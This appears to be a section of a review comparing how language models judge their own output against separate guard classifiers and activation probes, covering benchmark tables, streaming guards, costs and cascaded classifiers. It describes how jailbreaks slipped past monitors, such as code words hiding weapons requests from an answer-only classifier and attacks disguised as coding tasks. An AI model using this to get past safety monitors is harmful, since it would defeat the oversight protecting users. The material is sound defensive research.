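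Better judgement may matter more when the harm is subtle. Zhang and colleagues also tested the two distilled models on reasoning that an attacker had written to make a harmful request look innocent. Neither model ever recovered before training. After training, the Qwen model recovered in 23.5% of cases and the Llama model in 37%. The models may still have missed the harm in many of the remaining failures, but without their verdicts we cannot distinguish these from cases where they recognised it and continued.

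## How self-judgement compares with separate safety classifiers

A developer who doesn't trust a model to check its own answer can use a separate guard model instead. Two of the papers on self-judgement compare these approaches. In the first, repeated self-checks stopped about as many attacks as the best guards. In the second, a probe did better than two guards, while a prompted self-check caught about as much harmful text as the guards but flagged more harmless text that sounded dangerous. Each experiment has features that favour one of the approaches.

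### Self-checks while writing, guards afterwards

Phan and colleagues used Progressive Self-Reflection to have Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judge its own text at regular intervals. They compared this with six guards applied to the same model's ordinary answers. The table gives the attack success rate for the self-checks and three of the guards.

| Defence | HEx-PHI | Trivial Jailbreak | Malicious Instructions | Simple Safety Tests | StrongReject | Jailbreak Bench |
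|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 13.0% | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard | 11.2% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 9.0% |
| Granite Guardian | 18.5% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 13.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| NemoGuard | 9.4% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Self-checks to the end | 7.9% | 0% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 9.0% |

The self-checks did better than Llama Guard on five sets and equally well on the sixth. Against NemoGuard, they did better on two sets, worse on three and equally well on one. These counts follow the paper's table, but its text gives NemoGuard two wins and three losses. The self-checks' lead over NemoGuard on HEx-PHI is only about five requests, assuming a set of 330, which fits the reported percentages.

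Phan and colleagues also tested eight jailbreak attacks, which succeeded 35% of the time on average without a defence. Repeating the self-check until the end of the answer reduced this to 9.1%, compared with 10.9% for NemoGuard and 19.8% for Llama Guard. A single self-check reduced it only to 17.2%, so the method needed repeated checks to match NemoGuard.

The paper gives no false alarm rates for the guards. Its results on ordinary tasks cover only the unprotected model and the self-checks.

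### The same harmful prefixes for every judge

Any-Depth Alignment (Zhang et al.) tested two guards, a prompted self-check and its own probe on 500-token harmful prefills, using Gemma 2 9B as the model. The probe reads the model's activations at an inserted assistant header. The first four columns show how many prefills each judge caught. The last two show how often it flagged the model's answers to harmless prompts from XSTest, which sound dangerous, and MMLU, which are exam questions.

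| Judge | AdvBench | Jailbreak Bench | HEx-PHI | StrongReject | XSTest: false alarms | MMLU: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted self-check | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Probe | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The probe did best in every column, and Granite Guardian always did at least as well as the prompted self-check. Llama Guard 4 caught slightly less harm than the self-check and raised far fewer false alarms on XSTest, but it flagged 13% of the answers to exam questions. The software checked each of these answers repeatedly and counted even one flag as a false alarm, which probably hurt Llama Guard 4 because it was designed for complete answers.

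A guard's measured performance seems to depend at least as much on the test as on the guard. In the first comparison, Llama Guard removed about 68% of the successful HEx-PHI attacks and Granite Guardian about 47%. Here the figures for prefills based on HEx-PHI requests are 93% and 96%. The researchers may have used different versions of the guards, but the texts also differ. Zhang and colleagues' prefills came from a model they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and such text is probably easier to recognise than Qwen's answers.

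### What would make the comparison fair

In the first comparison, most of the useful guards judged complete answers, which gave them more evidence than a self-check has after 32 tokens. But a guard could only block the answer, whereas Progressive Self-Reflection could also go back and steer the model towards a safer one. Some of its success may therefore come from how the model rewrote its answer after the check.

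In the second comparison, every judge assessed the same prefixes, but Gemma had written none of them. The prompted self-check therefore tested how Gemma judges someone else's text, so it may have missed some of the leniency that models show towards their own work. The probe had an advantage over the guards because the researchers had trained it on readings from partial answers, whereas the guards normally judge complete ones.

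Zhang and colleagues also ran the guards in their jailbreak tests, where Gemma and Llama 2 wrote the answers. They report that the probe again matched or beat the guards. This is better evidence for the probe, although attack success measures accuracy only indirectly.

Judges can also use different definitions of harm, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much this affects scores. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as either safe or unsafe. On prompts from ToxicChat, the same verdicts from an early version of the 4B guard had an F1 of 66.2 when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 80.9 when it counted as safe. On prompts from Aegis, counting it as unsafe gave the higher F1, 90.9 compared with 75.3. A self-check can't be adjusted in this way unless its prompt explains the policy, so it may score lower than a guard only because the guard's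 training data used the benchmark's definition of harm.

A fair test would start with answers that the model under test had written, under both ordinary and jailbreak prompts. Researchers would cut all the answers at the same token counts and have people label each prefix for both detection and forecasting. The judges would then receive identical requests and prefixes:

- the writer, asked in its own turn and again in a fresh context
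- a probe on the writer's activations
- a guard trained on partial answers
- another general-purpose model of similar ability, given the same question as the writer

Including the last judge lets researchers separate the benefit of having written the text from the benefit of reading it well. A second probe, on another model's activations as it reads the same text, would let them make the same distinction for the first probe. Researchers would set each judge's threshold so that all the judges wrongly flag the same share of harmless answers, including ones about dangerous subjects.

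Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to part of this one in *SentGuard*. They showed stored answers one sentence at a time to several guards and to two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which received instructions but no examples. In each cell below, the first number is the share of harmful answers flagged within two sentences, and the second is the share of harmless answers flagged at any point.

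| Judge | BeaverTails | Safe-RLHF | XSTest | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9% / 24.6% | 93.5% / 29.3% | 89.7% / 11.7% | 39.4% / 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.7% / 13.4% | 74.1% / 10.5% | 88.5% / 4.9% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 76.6% / 10.8% | 92.0% / 15.3% | 89.7% / 3.8% | 52.8% / 4.0% |
| SentGuard 4B | 83.5% / 7.9% | 98.3% / 15.2% | 92.3% / 4.6% | 88.7% / 4.5% |

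On the first three sets, GPT-5.5 caught about as many harmful answers as Qwen3Guard-Stream but raised two to three times as many false alarms. The gap nearly disappeared on complete answers, where GPT-5.5 averaged an F1 of 86.1 over five test sets, compared with 88.7 for SentGuard. Even a very capable model therefore seems to need some training, or a better prompt, to judge fragments as well as a small specialised guard does.

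Neither general-purpose model had written the answers, so these were not self-judgements. The early scores also mix detection with forecasting, because a flag in the first two sentences counts as a success if the complete answer is harmful, even if those sentences are harmless.

### How current streaming guards work

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate language model with added classifiers that label each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe. It can flag a response at any point, but it judges each token using only the text so far. It can therefore flag a phrase such as "how to overdose" even when the answer goes on to discuss preventing overdoses.

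SentGuard instead checks the answer at the end of each sentence. A buffer holds back the newest text while the guard reads the request and the answer so far, and the main model keeps writing the next sentence. The user sees a sentence only after the guard has approved it, so the main drawback is a short delay at the start. To train the guard, Yu and colleagues built a dataset of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. They cut off harmful answers most often around the first unsafe sentence, so that the guard would learn where an answer becomes unsafe.

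*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) added a forecasting step to the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the guard flags a token, a second version of the guard predicts a summary of the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole answer and gives its own verdict. The software stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The table shows averages over four jailbreak attacks and four sets of harmless but sensitive prompts, with GPT-4o writing the answers.

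| Guard | Attack success | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 24.0% | 11.4% |
| FreoStream without forecasting | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% |

Forecasting removed three-quarters of the false alarms and let through only half a percentage point more attacks. The larger Qwen guard also blocked fewer harmless prompts than the smaller one, but it missed more attacks, so it may simply have had a higher threshold for blocking prompts.

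FreoStream has to predict what a different model will write. The answering model could sample its own continuations, which should give a better prediction, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods. FreoStream's second verdict can also take up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The answering model keeps writing during that time, so an operator who wants to keep harmful text from the user would have to withhold the answer until the verdict is ready.

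### A guard that reads the writer's activations

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, describes a method that falls between a separate safety classifier and a self-check. It trains a small network on the activations of the model that serves the user, without changing that model. The network combines hidden states from three layers, weighting the layers separately for each token. It then estimates the probability of each of 29 kinds of harm, each with its own threshold.

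The simplest version scores each position separately. Another keeps running averages of the hidden states:

m(t) = α × h(t) + (1 − α) × m(t − 1), where α = 1 − e^(−1/λ).

Here h(t) is the current hidden state, m(t) is the average, and λ sets how far back the average reaches. If λ is 20, a token from 20 positions earlier has about 37% of the weight of the newest one. PGuard keeps several averages with different values of λ, so it can respond to a single phrase as well as to a gradual change. A third version uses a recurrent network, which learns which information to keep.

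With Qwen3-8B as the main model, keeping running averages as memory raised the average F1 on eight sets of answers from 0.815 to 0.858. Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B scored 0.830, and the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers scored 0.866.

PGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes entirely from one test set, S-Eval, where PGuard scored 0.870 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 0.633. Without S-Eval, PGuard averages 0.856 and Qwen3Guard-Stream averages 0.858. PGuard also raised more false alarms, flagging an average of 4.5% of answers to harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, compared with 0.45% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

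By the definition used so far, PGuard's verdict is a self-judgement whenever the main model wrote the text. But most of the published tests used stored answers, which the main model only read. Replacing Qwen3-8B with a 122-billion-parameter model didn't help, and the version with running averages had an F1 of 0.839. If PGuard drew on a model's own understanding of harm, we might expect a far more capable model to do better. The result is consistent with the trained network supplying much of the judgement, though the labels may also be too noisy to show an improvement.

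Of the unsafe answers PGuard detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of their tokens. The activations also contain information about the request, so a harmful question may have triggered some of these early flags. Lin and colleagues don't report how many came before the answer itself became harmful.

Methods that read a model's activations can still be inaccurate. Lin and colleagues also ran *NExT-Guard*'s method on Qwen3-8B, and it flagged 58% of the harmless XSTest answers. They chose the threshold themselves because no official setting was available, so a better threshold might have avoided some of these errors.

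### What each check costs

Zhang and colleagues measured the time and memory needed for a single check with 8-billion-parameter models. Their probe took about 25 milliseconds and used 2 to 3 MB of extra memory, regardless of the answer's length. A guard that processed a 10,000-token answer from the beginning took nearly 500 milliseconds and used 938 MB.

The probe needs little extra computation because the main model has already processed the answer. Each check takes about as long as writing one more token, so checking every 25 tokens adds roughly 4% to the writing time. For a 10,000-token answer, the 400 checks take 10 seconds. A guard that reread the answer from the start at every check would need about 100 seconds, since its checks get longer as the answer grows.

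That setup puts the guard at a disadvantage, because a streaming guard can reuse its earlier computations and run on separate hardware while the main model writes. The larger burden is then the memory needed for a second model. Phan and colleagues estimate that adding Llama Guard roughly doubles the memory needed for an 8-billion-parameter model and more than triples it for a 3-billion-parameter model.

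PGuard uses activations the model already produces as it writes, so it doesn't need an inserted token. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it reduced the number of tokens the system could produce per second by less than 3%. With the hardware at full capacity, a separate guard raised the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the main model alone, while one version of PGuard raised it to 1.04 times.

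Developers who want these savings have to train PGuard again for every new model, even one from the same family. A probe may also stop working well after the model is fine-tuned. A separate guard can check text from any model, including one whose activations are private. A prompted self-check needs no training or second model, but the model has to process the question each time.

### Do the judges miss the same things?

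The main argument for a separate judge is that, with different training, it may not share the writer's blind spots.

Phan and colleagues' results only partly support this argument. CodeChameleon, an attack that hides requests in coding tasks, succeeded 75% of the time without a defence. Self-checks reduced this to 31%, NemoGuard to 38%, Llama Guard to 41% and Granite Guardian to 63%. The attack often got past the guards that read the conversation, as well as the model writing the response.

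Prompt Guard, which reads only the request, stopped CodeChameleon every time. But it was almost useless against the HEx-PHI requests and barely affected ReNeLLM, another attack that disguises requests. The self-checks cut ReNeLLM from 25% to 13%. Prompt Guard probably detects the form of certain attacks rather than the harm in them. A second judge seems to help most when it is given different evidence, and using a different model may matter less.

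If an operator blocked everything that either Prompt Guard or the self-checks flagged, an attack could succeed only by passing both. The average success rate over the eight attacks would be at most about 5%, compared with 9% for the self-checks alone. The combination would also produce the false alarms of both, and Phan and colleagues did not measure Prompt Guard's.

Lin and colleagues measured shared errors directly, on a small scale, although they don't present the result that way. They had Qwen3.5-Flash answer jailbreak prompts and judged the answers with PGuard, which read that model's activations, and with YuFeng-XGuard, a separate guard that reasons before giving its verdict. They also tested a *cascade*, in which the second judge reviews only answers the first has flagged.

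| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PGuard | 95.0% | 86.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 90.5% | 86.4% |
| Cascade | 100% | 86.4% |

These percentages fit a set with 22 unsafe answers, of which each judge caught 19. The cascade also caught 19, which is possible only if both judges caught the same 19 and missed the same three. If each judge had missed three answers at random, the chance of both missing the same three would be 1 in 1,540.

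PGuard wrongly flagged one answer and YuFeng-XGuard wrongly flagged two others, so requiring both to agree removed all three false alarms. Lin and colleagues conclude that the judges complement each other, which is true of their false alarms but not of their misses. Three answers is a very small sample, and they may have been unusually subtle or wrongly labelled. The two judges also define harm in related ways, since PGuard's categories are adapted from YuFeng-XGuard's.

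### Combining the judges

An operator can also merge the scores of two judges. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, give partial text the score

f = α × P(external) + (1 − α) × P(self),

where the first probability of harm comes from an external classifier and the second from a prompted self-check. They then change the model's weights to make it forget the harmful text that this score identifies. The results for different values of α were:

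| Weight on the external classifier | Attack success | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.50 | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.75 | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Adjusted for each text | 6.3% | 3.5% |

For the last row, α is the external score divided by the sum of both scores, which gives more weight to the higher score. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the combined score is 0.82, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. The method is therefore close to flagging an output whenever either judge flags it.

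The experiment doesn't show that two judges are better than one, because it never tested either alone. The "external classifier" is RAIN, which works by asking a model about its own text, so both scores may be forms of self-judgement. Attack success was measured after the model had been changed, which makes it only an indirect test of the detector. The paper's text also gives 5.9% and 2.6% for the last row, which are lower than the figures in its table.

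The evidence for cascades is stronger, and some of it comes from use on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic developed a cascade to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system had one classifier for requests and another that read answers without the request. Attackers got past the second by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the instructions.

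Anthropic replaced its earlier system with a single classifier that reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. Paid testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. That is about half the rate, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The new classifier cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the cost, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of the traffic, the average cost is

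c₁ + p × c₂.

In Anthropic's system, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. Together they therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second classifier on every exchange. The first classifier accounted for roughly three-quarters of that cost, so making it cheaper was the obvious way to save more.

The final system's first stage is a linear probe on the main model's activations. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. Anthropic reports that the probe and the classifier pick up partly different signals, so the combination resists attacks better than either alone. The whole system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier. Lin and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement for Gemini, with internal probes that pass on less than 10%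 of traffic.

When Anthropic ran its cascade on real traffic without letting it block anything, the cascade flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. Nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the cascade missed. To assess that, Anthropic relied on human testers, who spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the cascade. None found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

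A cascade can't catch harmful answers that its first stage misses. If a probe flags 98% of harmful answers and the separate classifier confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Anthropic could set a low threshold for the first stage because a false alarm there only triggers a second check. But an attack that leaves no trace in the activations the probe reads would never reach the separate classifier, so that classifier's independence wouldn't help.
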